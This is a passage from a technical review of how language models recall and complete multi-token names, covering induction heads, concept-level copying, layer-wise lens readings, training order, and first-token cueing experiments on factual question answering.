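2. At the new "New", the induction head compares the current token with these records. The record at "York" matches.
3. The induction head therefore attends to "York".
4. It copies "York" forward, which raises the score of "York" as the next token.

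After "York", the same steps produce "City". The general pattern is $[A][B] \dots [A] \to [B]$. Completing it takes two layers because, as *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) points out, $B$ and the second $A$ initially share no information. If the current token hasn't occurred before, the induction heads in Elhage and colleagues' small models attend to the start of the text and have no effect.

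Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, define induction heads by their behaviour on repeated sequences of random tokens. The head must attend to the token that followed the earlier occurrence of the current token, and raise that token's score. No stored bigram or phrase can help with random tokens, so induction heads can complete a name that never appeared in training. Elhage and colleagues also show induction heads operating on real names, including "Dursley" in the first paragraph of the first Harry Potter book, which the tokenizer splits.

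It is less certain how much of a large model's behaviour depends on induction heads. Olsson and colleagues studied 34 transformers and measured how much better each one predicted text when it had more earlier text. Removing induction heads from small models greatly reduced this benefit. For large models, they had mainly correlational evidence that induction heads account for most of the benefit. Finishing a name is also only a small part of the general ability they measured.

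Elhage and colleagues found simpler kinds of name completion in one-layer models. Their tokenizer treats "Ralph" as one token after a space but splits it into "R" and "alph" at the start of a paragraph. Some heads at "R" attended to an earlier, whole "Ralph" and predicted "alph". In another case, an earlier "Israel" raised the score of "nes" after "K", as in "Knesset", Israel's parliament.

The "Knesset" case doesn't fit neatly into any of the three routes. The name isn't in the prompt, yet the head uses more than the current token. It combines the answer prefix "K" with a related word and an association stored in its weights. A head at "New" could in principle do the same by attending to "Liberty" and raising the score of "York". This mechanism would be simple but would still use the question.

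### Copying whole names

The induction heads described so far copy one token at a time. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) distinguish these token-level heads from concept-level heads, which copy a word or name as a unit. They searched for both kinds in four models with about 7 to 8 billion parameters.

To find concept-level heads, Feucht and colleagues used prompts in which a run of random tokens and a name appear once and then start to repeat. For example, the name might be "waxwing", a kind of bird, split into the tokens "w", "ax" and "wing". The repeat stops after "w", so the next token should be "ax". In a corrupted version of the prompt, different random tokens replace the whole first half, including the name. The researchers then took one head's output from the normal run, at the position just before the second "w", and patched it into the corrupted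 run.

If this raises the probability of "ax", the head must have carried information about a token two steps ahead. The head's concept-copying score is the average increase over 1,024 names. A similar test for token-level heads replaced the names with random tokens and measured the increase for the next token. Another test checked whether heads carry random tokens two steps ahead. The largest effects in that test were at most a third of those for names, so concept-level heads don't just copy lists of tokens.

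Single heads have small effects. The strongest concept-level head in Llama-2-7b raised the probability of the second token by only 0.0011, about ten times the score of the next strongest head. The scores are useful for ranking heads, but no single head explains how a model completes a name.

Token-level and concept-level heads also attend to different places. When a model is about to copy "windowpane", which is split into "window", "p" and "ane", token-level heads attend to "window", the next token to write. Concept-level heads attend to "ane", where the model has combined the pieces. For "New York City", concept-level heads would attend to "City".

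Feucht and colleagues then ablated the heads by replacing their outputs with averages from 1,024 random documents. In each of 1,024 prompts per task, the models had to complete the last item in a list of ten words by translating it, giving a synonym or antonym, changing its capitalisation or copying it. The results for Llama-2-7b were as follows.

| Task | Without concept-level heads | Without token-level heads |
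|---|---|---|
| Translation, synonyms, antonyms | Accuracy falls | Accuracy holds up |
| Copying random tokens | Accuracy holds up | Accuracy collapses |
| Copying English words | Accuracy holds up | Accuracy holds up |

Removing about 80 concept-level heads, of the model's 1,024 heads in total, produced the greatest contrast between translation and copying random tokens. The model can still copy English words after either ablation because it can use the other route. A familiar name such as "New York City" should behave like the English words, and an unfamiliar one more like the random tokens.

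Removing just 32 token-level heads made Llama-2-7b paraphrase a sentence it should have repeated. For instance, it wrote "many times" where the original had "in many cases". The model could still copy the meaning but not all of the exact wording.

These tasks score only the first token of each word, so they give limited evidence about completion. The concept-copying scores are more relevant because they measure the second token.

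In a translation experiment on whole words, Feucht and colleagues patched the outputs of concept-level heads from a Spanish-to-Italian prompt into a Japanese-to-Chinese prompt, repeating the patch at every generated token. The model then tended to write the word from the first prompt in Chinese. Concept-level heads therefore seem to carry a meaning that the model can express in more than one language. *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces* (Feucht, Wallace and Bau, 2025) adds support from word analogies. Transforming Llama-2-7b's internal states with the weights of concept-level heads raised accuracy on analogies such as Athens − Greece + China = Beijing from 47% to 80%. The weights of token-level heads worked better for changes in spelling, such as coding − code + dance = dancing.

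The division between token-level and concept-level heads is less clear in some models. In Pythia-6.9b, removing token-level heads also made the model worse at translation and at producing synonyms and antonyms. Pythia was trained on much less text than the other three models, and Feucht and colleagues suggest that the two kinds of copying may not have fully separated as a result. In OLMo-2-7b, removing concept-level heads also made the model worse at copying random tokens.

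Morand and colleagues provide separate evidence that models copy names as units. Even with the original passage available, their best model reproduced at most 19% of random three-token sequences from the same text, far below its rate for names. If the model copied only token by token, random sequences should be as easy to copy as names of the same length. Part of the gap may arise because names, unlike random sequences, have a natural beginning, which makes it easier to find where to start copying.

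### One name, with and without a copy in the prompt

For "New York City", the routes would contribute as follows once the model has written "New".

| Route | Prompt that doesn't mention the name | Prompt that mentions the name |
|---|---|---|
| Bigram prediction | "New" weakly favours "York", and "York" then favours "City" | No change |
| Memory of a token sequence | Little help with "York", but "New York" strongly favours "City" | No change |
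| Memory of the whole name | Favours "York" and then "City", if the model has already recalled the name | The model may get the representation from the prompt instead of recalling it |
| Token-level copying | Nothing to copy | Copies "York", then "City" |
| Concept-level copying | Nothing to copy | Carries the whole name from "City", and could also support "Nueva York" in a Spanish answer |

When the prompt doesn't mention the name, memory of the whole name gives strong support to "York". The only other possible source of strong support is the "Knesset" type of association, which could link "Liberty" and "New" directly to "York". Both depend on the question in some way. Sources that ignore the question leave "Zealand" and "Jersey" as serious competitors. "City" is then much easier to predict, because "New York" has already ruled out those alternatives.

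When the prompt does mention the name, it provides extra support for every token, including "New", which the model could copy instead of recalling. An experiment on recall therefore has to keep the answer out of the prompt, including any worked examples before the question.

Copying can also favor a wrong answer. In "Many visitors come from New Zealand. The Statue of Liberty is located in New", an induction head would promote "Zealand". If the prompt mentions both New York and New Zealand, two different tokens have followed "New", and the simple algorithm doesn't determine which one to copy. Saanum and Schulz (2025) studied this kind of conflict in Qwen2.5-1.5B in *Not all induction heads are created equal*. They found that induction heads differ in which of the possible next tokens they attend to, and that the choice depends on context, so the rest of the prompt may determine which name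 a model copies.

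## Are the first and later tokens computed differently?

Later answer tokens become readable in shallower layers than the first token does, and some models learn to continue an answer before they learn to start it. Both findings fit the recall-and-completion account, but the layer measurements probably compare different sets of facts, and the training evidence comes mostly from tasks where the model recalls something from the prompt. Neither finding shows which attention heads and MLPs produce "York" after "New".

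### The layer at which each token appears

The main layer-by-layer evidence comes from Gupta and colleagues. They tested GPT2-XL, Pythia-6.9B, Llama2-7B and Llama3-8B on prompts like the one about the Statue of Liberty, taken from MQuAKE, a dataset of factual questions. They kept only correct predictions and grouped the answers by length, from one to three tokens. They then measured each answer token as follows.

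1. Run the model and note the token it predicts after the last layer.
2. Apply the tuned lens at every layer, which ranks the whole vocabulary each time.
3. Record the earliest layer at which the predicted token reaches a given rank, such as first place.
4. Average that layer over all the facts in the group.

These are the approximate averages for Pythia-6.9B, which has 32 layers.

| Predicted token | Layer at which it first ranks top |
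|---|---|
| Determiner such as "the", in ordinary text | 5 |
| One-token answer | 15 |
| Three-token answer, first token | 27 |
| Three-token answer, second token | 20 |
| Three-token answer, third token | 12 |

If "New York City" followed the average pattern, "New" would be readable only near the top of the network, while "City" would be readable less than halfway up. In Llama3-8B, too, the first token of a longer answer appeared at a much later layer than the rest.

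Gupta and colleagues also ran an early-exit test, which counted how often the lens's top token at each layer matched the model's final prediction. In early layers, later answer tokens matched much more often than the first token did. The effect was clearest in Pythia-6.9B, for the second token of two-token answers and the third token of three-token answers.

This test avoids one weakness of the main measurement, which counts a token as having appeared even if it is no longer ranked first in the next layer. But the test isn't independent confirmation, because it applies the same lens to the same internal states.

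### Which facts the averages compare

The numbers 27, 20 and 12 don't seem to describe three steps in writing the same answers, because the number of prompts changes from one token to the next. For two-token answers in Pythia-6.9B, Gupta and colleagues list 353 prompts at the first token and 2,085 at the second. The two counts would be equal if the model had written both tokens itself and the researchers had kept only fully correct answers.

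The most likely explanation is that Gupta and colleagues used teacher forcing and scored the second token separately. They don't say they did this, and their appendix suggests otherwise. It describes letting the model generate as many tokens as the correct answer has and then comparing its output with that answer.

If both counts come from the same pool of prompts, the model got the first token right on at most 353 (17%) of the 2,085 facts at the second position. The average layer for the second token would then come mostly from facts that the model had failed to recall.

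That changes what the result means. When a model doesn't know where the statue is and someone supplies "New", it can only lean on the name itself, so it's unsurprising if "York" appears early. The facts that the model did recall might show the same pattern or a weaker one. A fairer comparison would use only the $N$ facts on which the model gets every token right, and average the difference within each fact:

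$$\bar{\Delta} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{f} \left[L_1(f) - L_2(f)\right],$$

where $L_k(f)$ is the layer at which the $k$-th answer token of fact $f$ first ranks top. A positive average would mean that second tokens appear earlier than the first tokens of the same answers.

If the researchers did supply the first token, the counts mean that the model got the second token right about six times as often as the first. This supports the claim that later tokens need less recall, as does the experiment in which Sok and colleagues gave models the first token as a cue.

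A separate analysis of wrong answers largely avoids the counting problem. Gupta and colleagues let the models write several tokens, then had Gemini 2.5 judge whether the result was a factual answer and where it ended. Because the models wrote these answers, the first and later tokens come from the same answers. The second token of two-token answers still appeared earlier than the first in all four models, and so did the third token of three-token answers. Mixing different facts therefore doesn't fully explain this order, at least when the model is wrong.

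The layer at which a token appears is still a poor measure of how much recall it needs. In the table, a one-token answer appears around layer 15, earlier than the second token of a three-token answer. Yet the model has no earlier answer tokens from which to predict a one-token answer, so it has to recall the answer or guess. If a later layer meant more recall, a token like "York" would need more recall than a complete one-token answer.

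Gupta and colleagues suggest that starting a longer answer is harder because the model must anticipate the tokens that follow. That would explain why the first tokens of longer answers appear so late, but not why their second tokens appear later than one-token answers. Familiarity may also contribute. Tokenizers tend to give common words their own token, so one-token answers are probably better-known names on average. Among wrong answers, longer answers took no more layers than one-token answers.

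### What an early reading means

Some of the early readability may come from the tuned lens, which applies a correction trained to reproduce the model's final predictions. In the first few layers, the vector at the position of "New" is still largely the starting vector for "New". A correction that has learned which tokens usually follow "New" could produce "York" from this vector before the model has done much computation.

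Gupta and colleagues checked for a different bias, a preference for common tokens created by the lens itself. They retrained the lens for Pythia-6.9B with the influence of the token "the" cut by a factor of 1,000, and "the" still ranked first very often in early layers. This is good evidence that the preference doesn't come from the lens, but it doesn't test whether the lens has learned common pairs of tokens.

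*Darkness Visible* (2026) illustrates how much the choice of lens matters. The table below shows how often each lens ranked the correct next token first in a 12-layer model, over 204,800 tokens.

| Point in the network | Logit lens | Tuned lens |
|---|---|---|
| Before any layer | 0.7% | 3.5% |
| After the first layer | 3.0% | 9.0% |
| After the sixth layer | 8.6% | 16.2% |
| After the last layer | 39.0% | 39.0% |

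The paper attributes the difference to the tuned lens correcting an underestimate. That may be right, but the layer at which a token "appears" still depends on the lens. The paper's examples show the same contrast as the factual answers. "Lincoln" becomes the top prediction after "Abraham" in the first layer, while "second", in a prompt about the speed of light, becomes the top prediction only in the last layer.

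Token frequency is another possible confounder, because the comparison between answer positions doesn't hold it constant. In the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, the ten most common tokens in Wikipedia made up more than 75% of the top-ranked predictions, compared with 33% of the final predictions. Later answer tokens can be common ones, such as "of" or a full stop, and these could rank first in early layers mainly because they are common.

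Even a perfect lens would show only part of what produces a token. If "York" is already the top token after layer 20, heads and MLPs above that layer can't have put it there, though they may still be needed to keep it there. Agarwal draws a similar distinction between information that is available at a layer and information that controls the output. Components below layer 20 could also help produce both "New" and "York". Gupta and colleagues used activation patching only on multiple-choice and sentiment tasks, so their results on facts don't establish which components matter.

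An early "York" also doesn't show that the model is relying on word sequences, because the model might already have chosen the whole name. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) reports that a readout of internal states could distinguish between concepts that begin with the same token, as "New York" and "New Zealand" do. The test was small, with 37 such pairs in each of the two larger models, but it suggests that an internal state can encode more of a name than its first token.

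Attention in a given layer can't use what a higher layer has computed at an earlier position. If "York" becomes readable at layer 20, it can't depend on a choice the model makes at the word "in" only at layer 27. Any representation of the whole name that helps produce "York" would have to exist in a lower layer, perhaps at "Liberty".

### Facts and memorised phrases

If models finish names from memorised word sequences, they should produce "City" after "New York" in a similar way to the end of a stock phrase. Researchers compared facts with stock phrases well before the recent work on answer positions.

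One small experiment applied causal tracing to the 48-layer GPT2-XL on about 40 prompts. It added noise to one token of each prompt to find the layers where the information needed for the answer moved from that token to the last position.

| Kind of prompt | Example | Layers of transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed strings outside ordinary English | ".co." → "uk" | about 7–13 |
| Common English phrases | "From Wikipedia, the free" → "encyclopedia" | about 15–22 |
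| Facts | "The capital city of Wales is called" → "Cardiff" | about 25–35 |

This evidence suggests that the model completes stock phrases using information that arrives earlier than the information it uses for facts. The order stayed the same when the amount of noise was changed moderately. But the kinds of prompt also differed in other ways. The fact prompts tended to have more words between the noised token and the end, although a few checks suggested that this mattered little. They were also harder for the model, and there were too few examples to separate the effect of difficulty well from that of the kind of prompt.

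Haviv, Cohen and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Transformer Memorization Recall Through Idioms*, found more similarity. They tested whether models could supply the last word of 814 English idioms, such as "molehill" after "make a mountain out of a", and used the logit lens to follow the prediction through the layers. When a model completed an idiom correctly, the predicted token first rose to the top of the ranking while its probability stayed low. Its probability then rose sharply in the upper layers. These two phases were much less distinct for ordinary Wikipedia text and for idioms the model got wrong.

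Haviv and colleagues repeated the analysis on 17,855 factual statements with GPT-2 medium, which has 24 layers. The model completed 786 of them correctly. These showed the same two phases, with the answer's probability starting to rise quickly at about layer 16. The main difference was that the answer's average probability fell from 0.62 to 0.21 in the last two layers. They think this happened because facts often have several acceptable continuations. In 82 of the 100 prompts they checked by hand, the model's top five tokens included more than one correct continuation.

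They also switched off parts of the MLPs in GPT-2 medium. This often changed the predicted end of an idiom when done in early layers, but rarely when done in upper layers. They ran this test only on idioms, so the evidence for a similarity between idioms and facts comes from the lens readings.

The GPT2-XL experiment and the idiom study conflict less than they seem to. Haviv and colleagues removed an idiom if most of their four test models could predict its last word from a short part of the phrase. Predicting the last word of the remaining idioms required most or all of the phrase, whereas ".co." is enough to predict "uk". The amount of input a prediction needs may therefore matter more than whether the prediction states a fact. If so, predicting "York" should take more work than predicting "City", because "New" alone doesn't determine "York".

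Both experiments examined one token per prompt. When the tokenizer split the missing word, Haviv and colleagues scored only its first token. The experiments show how models might treat different kinds of completion, but they don't follow any answer from its first token to its last.

### When the two skills develop

Another way to separate starting an answer from continuing it is to look at when the model learns each during training. If it learns one long before the other, it probably doesn't use exactly the same process for both.

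Daniels and colleagues tested this with sequences of vectors, each made of five numbers. Every sequence has its own fixed matrix $U$, which rotates or reflects one vector to give the next:

$$x_{i+1} = U x_i.$$

Each training example contains segments from several sequences, mixed together. A label at the start of each segment shows which sequence the segment belongs to. The labels are reassigned at random in every example, so the model must learn from the context which label goes with which sequence. When a sequence resumes after an interruption, the first vector of the new segment corresponds to "New", because the model can identify it only from the label. The second vector corresponds to "York", because the model can also use the first vector to identify it.

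The main model, which had 2.4 million parameters, improved at predicting later vectors well before it could predict the first one after a label. Its error on the first vector stayed high until about 15 million training examples when the context contained one sequence, and until about 25 million when it contained five, then dropped abruptly. This order is surprising because the label is enough to predict every vector in the segment, provided the model has learned the sequence from the context.

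Daniels and colleagues then changed the test prompts to find out what the model was using.

| Change to the prompt | First vector after the label | Later vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the label with another sequence's label | Prediction goes wrong | Predictions barely change |
| Make every sequence pass through the same vector when it resumes | Prediction is accurate | Predictions become much worse |
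| Use a label that hasn't appeared before | Model can't identify the vector | Predictions hold up early in training, then become worse |

The first change shows that the model uses the label to start a sequence but makes little use of it afterwards. In the second, the first vector no longer identifies the sequence, so the model needs the label to predict the second vector. The model fails to use the label, and with two sequences in the context, the error on the second vector rises from about 0.01 to about 1. The equivalent for factual answers would be a prefix that several names share, such as "New". A language model with the same weakness would recall "New" correctly but be unable to use the question to choose "York".

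However, after about 30 million training examples, an unfamiliar label also made later predictions worse. The label therefore affects the process that continues a sequence, even though that process can't use it to identify the right sequence.

Daniels and colleagues also looked for the smallest set of connections between components that could make each prediction. The last two columns show squared error, so lower is better.

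| Connections kept | Number | Error on first vector | Error on second vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 32,936 | 0.002 | 0.004 |
| Circuit for first vector | 200 | 0.01 | 0.64 |
| Circuit for second vector | 40 | 0.32 | 0.02 |

Each circuit performs its own task fairly well and the other task badly, and the two share no connections. This is strong evidence for separate processes in this model, but the circuits could still share attention heads, since two circuits can use the same head through different connections. Each circuit's error is also about five times the full model's, so the full model must use other connections too. The search covered only one arrangement of five sequences, in a model from an earlier training run.

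Daniels and colleagues tested saved training checkpoints of OLMo-2 7B, a full-size language model. They gave it two example translations between Spanish and English, followed by a new sentence. When the examples used the meaningless labels "X:" and "Y:", accuracy on the first token of the translation jumped after about 50,000 training steps. Accuracy on the second token was higher and improved more gradually. Replacing the final "Y:" with an unfamiliar "Z:" made no clear difference to accuracy on the second token, which suggests that the model didn't depend on the label once the translation had begun.

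The gap disappeared when the labels were "Spanish:" and "English:", so the model could start a translation well before step 50,000. It had been unable to work out from two examples that "Y:" should be followed by a translation.

This matters for factual answers because both the toy task and the "X:" and "Y:" prompts mainly test recall from context. "The Statue of Liberty is located in" states the relation in ordinary words whose meaning is already in the weights, so in that respect it is closer to the version with "Spanish:" and "English:", where the gap closed. Translation isn't a direct test of stored facts either, since the prompt contains the sentence to translate. The results show that a model can learn to continue an answer before it learns to start one, but they don't show that this happens with the Statue of Liberty prompt.

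A few examples suggest that Pythia-70M acquired stored knowledge in a similar order. *LensLapse* (2026), which presents a browser tool for viewing lens readings across 38 training checkpoints, reports the step at which the model first acquired each of several completions.

| Kind of completion | Expected token | Training step |
|---|---|---|
| Computer code | "b" after "return a +" | 1,000 |
| Idioms and grammatical agreement | "much" | 2,000 |
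| Idioms and grammatical agreement | "time" | 3,000 |
| Fact | "Tokyo" | 8,000 |
| Fact | "Washington" | 32,000 |

This result fits Chang and Bergen's finding that Pythia 1B comes closest to bigram predictions very early in training. But it comes from a handful of different prompts in a very small model, not from successive tokens of the same answers. Progress on the facts was also uneven. In the prompt about Japan's capital, the probability of "the" peaked partway through training before "Tokyo" overtook it.

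### Why training might produce a split

In the notation of the chain rule, training with teacher forcing raises the sum

$$\sum_i \log p(y_i \mid q, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1}).$$

The model can learn to predict the later tokens with shortcuts that use the correct prefix. Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that these shortcuts make the first token harder to learn.

They tested the argument on their star-shaped graphs, which they call path-star graphs. The prompt lists the connections in random order and names the start and the goal. The answer is the path from the start to the goal. For example, if the graph has the arms S–A–B–C and S–D–E–F and the goal is F, the answer is S, D, E, F.

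Teacher forcing makes most of this path easy to predict. Once D is in the context, the model can find the connection from D in the prompt and copy E, then get F from E in the same way. An induction head could do this without using the goal. Only D is hard to predict, because the model has to determine which arm leads to F.

If the model learned to predict the whole path from the prompt alone, each node could help it learn the simple method of starting at F and working backwards. Once the model can predict E and F using the shortcut, training on those tokens no longer helps it learn this method. It can then learn the method only from D, and getting D right requires every backward step to be right. Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that with $|C|$ candidate operations at each of $l$ steps, the model may have to search through about $|C|^l$ combinations.

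The experiments support this. Transformers and Mamba, a different type of network, learned 200,000 training graphs perfectly, but on new graphs of the same shape with $d$ arms, they chose the right first node only about $1/d$ of the time, no better than chance. When Bachmann and Nagarajan supplied a random first node, the models followed that arm to its end nearly 100% of the time, even when it led away from the goal. They did so less often on graphs with many arms.

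Two changes to training helped. When the models had to write the path backwards from the goal, every step had only one possible answer, and even models trained from scratch learned the task much better. The other change hid the correct earlier nodes during training, so the models couldn't use the shortcut. Most graphs were then too hard to learn at all, but on some easier graphs the models learned the whole path, including the first node. In one such case, accuracy on the later nodes rose first, as expected if the model was working backwards from the goal.

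The same training pressure should affect names, though probably less. Suppose a model has learned common word sequences but nothing about the statue's location. The probabilities below are invented.

| Token | Probability | Surprisal in bits |
|---|---|---|
| New | 0.01 | 6.64 |
| York | 0.35 | 1.51 |
| City | 0.80 | 0.32 |

About 78% of the total surprisal falls on "New", so learning the fact would improve the model's predictions most there. At "York", 1.51 bits remain, so using the question can still improve the prediction. There is little left to gain at "City". The difference between how the first and later tokens are computed should therefore be largest for names whose first token nearly determines the rest.

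The path-star results help explain why a model might rely on the prefix for later tokens, but they give much less reason to expect it to struggle with the first token of a fact. Every path-star graph is new, and finding its first node takes several steps of reasoning. A fact, however, can appear many times in training text, and each appearance directly teaches the model to connect the statue with "New".

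### Evidence about components

The closest evidence about model components concerns text that language models have memorised word for word. In *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery*, Lasy, Knees and Woltran (2025) looked for the circuits that start a memorised passage and those that continue it. They found that the circuits that could start a passage could also continue it, but not all circuits that could continue a passage could start one.

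This separation is less complete than the one Daniels and colleagues found in their toy model. If facts work like memorised passages, the components that recall "New" could also produce "York". Other components might help produce "York" but be unable to produce "New".

*Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024) examines how memorised text depends on its trigger, the opening words that prompt the model to recite it. Some later tokens didn't causally depend on the model's internal states at the trigger, and no single one of those states encoded the whole passage. The paper suggests that a model may memorise only some of the tokens and fill in the rest with its general knowledge of language. "New York City" could work similarly, with the question determining "New" and perhaps "York", and ordinary language prediction supplying "City". But most memorised tokens did depend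 on the trigger, through middle-layer representations, so continuing a passage isn't always a shallow process.

Results on memorised passages may not carry over to facts, because a passage usually has one correct continuation, while a model can express a fact in many ways and in answer to many questions. No published study appears to trace the components behind every token of a fact stored in a model's weights. Such a study would patch the same components at each answer position for the same set of facts.

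## What happens when the model is given the correct start?

If a model can't recall the first token of "New York City" but can complete the rest, supplying "New" should be enough to fix the answer. Sok and colleagues tested this on thousands of questions with a method they call First-Token Cueing. Supplying the correct first token fixed between a fifth and a half of the errors, depending on the model. A control showed that the models still used the question while completing the answer, so they weren't just following common word pairs.

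### Supplying one token

The experimenters split the correct answer with the model's own tokenizer and put the first token at the start of the model's response. The model then generates the rest, always choosing the most probable next token. If the answer is "New York City", teacher forcing would also supply "York" before testing "City". Here the model continues from its own output, so a mistake at the second token can make later tokens wrong too.

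The study covered 16 open models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 270 million to 72 billion parameters. The main results exclude one-token answers, because the cue would be the whole answer. These are the results for seven of the models on the three English benchmarks.

| Model | Questions | Errors without the cue | Errors the cue corrected | Right answers the cue broke |
|---|---|---|---|---|
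| Gemma-3 270M | 11,593 | 10,875 | 21.6% | 37.2% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 11,593 | 3,856 | 44.6% | 4.9% |
| Llama-3.2 3B | 12,253 | 5,936 | 48.6% | 8.1% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 12,253 | 4,628 | 46.3% | 5.5% |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 12,253 | 3,058 | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 12,411 | 10,554 | 31.9% | 19.3% |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | 12,411 | 4,006 | 44.5% | 4.8% |

Giving the model the correct start fixed between 40% and 50% of errors in every model except the three least accurate. Larger models made fewer errors, but the share fixed was about the same. The correct start also made some right answers wrong, possibly because those questions have several acceptable answers. For instance, a model that would have written "NYC" has to continue from "New".

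Another language model graded the responses, and it could have inflated the gain by favouring answers that began correctly. An author checked 200 of its grades and agreed with 93%. In 13 of the 14 disagreements, the grader had rejected a correct answer, and nine of those 13 answers were produced with the cue, so the grading, if anything, understates the effect.

The gain also depends on which token the experimenters supply. A random first token lowered accuracy in all 16 models on all three benchmarks, by 22.7 percentage points on average. A neutral opening, "Given the question, my answer is:", changed Llama-3.1 8B's accuracy by less than one point. Sok and colleagues also gave this model the most probable first token other than the correct one.

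| Benchmark | No cue | Correct first token | Most probable other token |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 66.3% | 86.1% | 51.7% |
| NQ-Open | 35.4% | 58.2% | 27.4% |
| WebQuestions | 38.9% | 53.9% | 30.6% |

An accuracy of 51.7% is surprisingly high for answers with a wrong start. The models sometimes reached the right name later in the response, and some of the starting tokens could probably begin an acceptable variant of the answer. The test still shows that narrowing the options to one plausible start isn't enough to produce the gain.

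### Longer prefixes and other languages

Sok and colleagues also looked for the shortest correct prefix that fixed each error, supplying one token, then two, and so on up to the full answer. For Llama-3.1 8B, the first token alone fixed more errors than all longer prefixes combined. In 13 of the 16 models, the shortest prefix that worked was most often one token, even for answers of five or more tokens. The three least accurate models often needed the whole answer when it was long.

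In the largest model of each family, 15–19% of errors remained even after the model received the full correct answer. A model also has to stop where the answer ends. When given the complete answers "Colorado" and "Cow", Llama-3.1 8B continued them to "Colorado River" and "Cowpox".

The gain shrinks as answers get longer. It ranged from 12 to 70 points for one-token answers and from 2 to 12 points for answers of five or more tokens. With a longer answer, the model still has more tokens to get right after it is given the first one.

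Sok and colleagues tested models on questions with answers in seven languages, and the cue also raised every model's accuracy in every language. The table gives the results for Llama-3.1 8B, along with two properties of its tokenizer.

| Language | Accuracy without the cue | Gain in points | First token is a single character | Tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 37.9% | 23.8 | 19.5% | 3.6 |
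| Spanish | 27.5% | 26.7 | 21.9% | 4.0 |
| Russian | 18.6% | 15.7 | 56.3% | 5.5 |
| Japanese | 17.6% | 19.5 | 49.7% | 5.6 |
| Chinese | 17.1% | 18.2 | 64.1% | 5.2 |
| Korean | 12.9% | 18.8 | 65.2% | 4.9 |
| Arabic | 9.3% | 16.8 | 38.1% | 5.1 |

Single-character cues are much more common outside English and Spanish, and the gains are smaller. A Chinese or Korean character narrows down a name much more than a Cyrillic letter, which may be why Russian gains least here despite having the highest accuracy of the five non-Latin languages.

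These differences make the gain a less reliable measure of failed recall. Even if a model had equal knowledge of the same facts in Russian and Spanish, the gain could be smaller in Russian because the tokenizer cuts Russian names into smaller pieces.

### Errors at the first token

The cue acts on the first answer token, and in Llama-3.1 8B entropy drops sharply after that token. Sok and colleagues found that first-token entropy predicts errors in all 16 models. AUROC here is the chance that the model was less certain at the start of a randomly chosen wrong answer than at the start of a randomly chosen right one. It ranged from 0.63 to 0.83, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

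They also ranked the correct first token among all the tokens the model could have started its answer with. These are averages over the 16 models.

| Rank of the correct first token | Errors the cue corrected | Share of all errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5% | 7.4% |
| 2–5 | 65.5% | 21.6% |
| 6–50 | 50.7% | 30.0% |
| 51–1,000 | 37.5% | 27.4% |
| Below 1,000 | 30.3% | 13.6% |

At rank 1, the model already starts with the correct token, so the cue adds nothing. The 5.5% presumably comes from small differences between runs. More surprisingly, the model correctly completed 30% of the answers in the last row once it had the start, even though more than a thousand other tokens had been more probable than the correct one.

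Snel and Oh (2025), in *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones*, found a similar drop in uncertainty within wrong text. They studied responses based on supplied documents, after annotators had marked the unsupported passages in the responses. In four Llama-2 and Mistral models, entropy distinguished the first token of an unsupported passage from supported text with an AUROC of nearly 0.8, but the AUROC for later tokens was only slightly above 0.5. Once a model has started a false statement, it continues about as confidently as it would a true one. Because the responses drew on documents, the result isn't direct evidence about recall from the weights.

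A correct first token can also lead to a wrong answer. Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination as Commitment Failure*, added up the probabilities of all the tokens that could begin an acceptable form of the correct answer. In nine instruction-tuned models, this total was at least 0.2 in 16–47% of errors. About a fifth of these errors started with a wrong token, sometimes because the probability was split among several possible starts of the correct answer. In one example, the correct answer was Saint Basil's Cathedral and the total was 0.50, but it was split among three tokens, so the most likely token was "Mos", the start of "Moscow", at 0.31.

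The other four-fifths started with an acceptable token and went wrong later, as when a model writes "Adam Levine" instead of "Adam Smith". Yeom and colleagues found that such cases make up 12–37% of all errors, depending on the model, which is much more than the 7.4% in the table above. Part of the gap arises because they count the starts of all acceptable answers instead of just one.

The scoring method probably also matters. Yeom and colleagues used string matching and scored Llama-3.1 70B at 44.7% on a mix of TriviaQA and NQ-Open. Sok and colleagues used a language model as the grader and scored the same model at 91% on TriviaQA and 54% on NQ-Open. If string matching marks correct answers as wrong, many of them will look like answers that started correctly and then went wrong. So most errors probably do begin at the first token, but the exact share is uncertain.

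### Does the cue give the answer away?

A correct first token narrows the possible answers. If the question asks which city hosted the 1900 Olympics and the cue is "P", a model could guess "Paris" without knowing anything about the event. Correcting an error by guessing like this wouldn't show that the model had stored the fact.

Sok and colleagues first looked for errors where the correct start was already among the model's likely first tokens. For each question, they took the most probable first tokens that together made up 95% of the probability, and had the model complete every one. In Llama-3.1 8B, one of these candidates matched the start of the correct answer in 43% of errors. The cue fixed 54% of those errors, possibly just by selecting that candidate.

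For the other 57% of errors, the correct start wasn't among the candidates, but the cue still fixed 40% of these errors. Trying every candidate and counting the question as solved if any completion was right would have fixed only 25%. The cue therefore gives the model something that its own likely starts don't, which could be the extra information the objection is about.

If the correct start helps by identifying the answer, it should help most when only one answer in the dataset begins that way. In Llama-3.1 8B, on questions where the correct start wasn't a candidate, giving it to the model beat trying all candidates by 8 points when the start was unique, by 15–16 points when 2–20 answers shared it, and by almost nothing when more than 20 did. When answers share a start, the model needs the question to pick the right one, so these results are hard to explain by the start alone.

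As a second check, the models reasoned through each question in writing 16 times, with no cue. For Llama-3.1 8B, at least one attempt was right for 77% of the errors that the cue had fixed, compared with 59% of all its errors. For the 70B model, the figures were 62% and 47%. This suggests that the models could produce many of the answers without the cue. But both methods may just work better on easier questions, and one of 16 attempts could be right by chance.

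### The crossed-cue control

The crossed-cue control tests the objection more directly by using each token as both a correct and an incorrect cue. Sok and colleagues paired questions that asked for the same type of answer, such as a person or a place. For every question, the correct start wasn't among the model's candidates, and neither question's start could begin an acceptable answer to the other. The model answered each question twice, once with each start.

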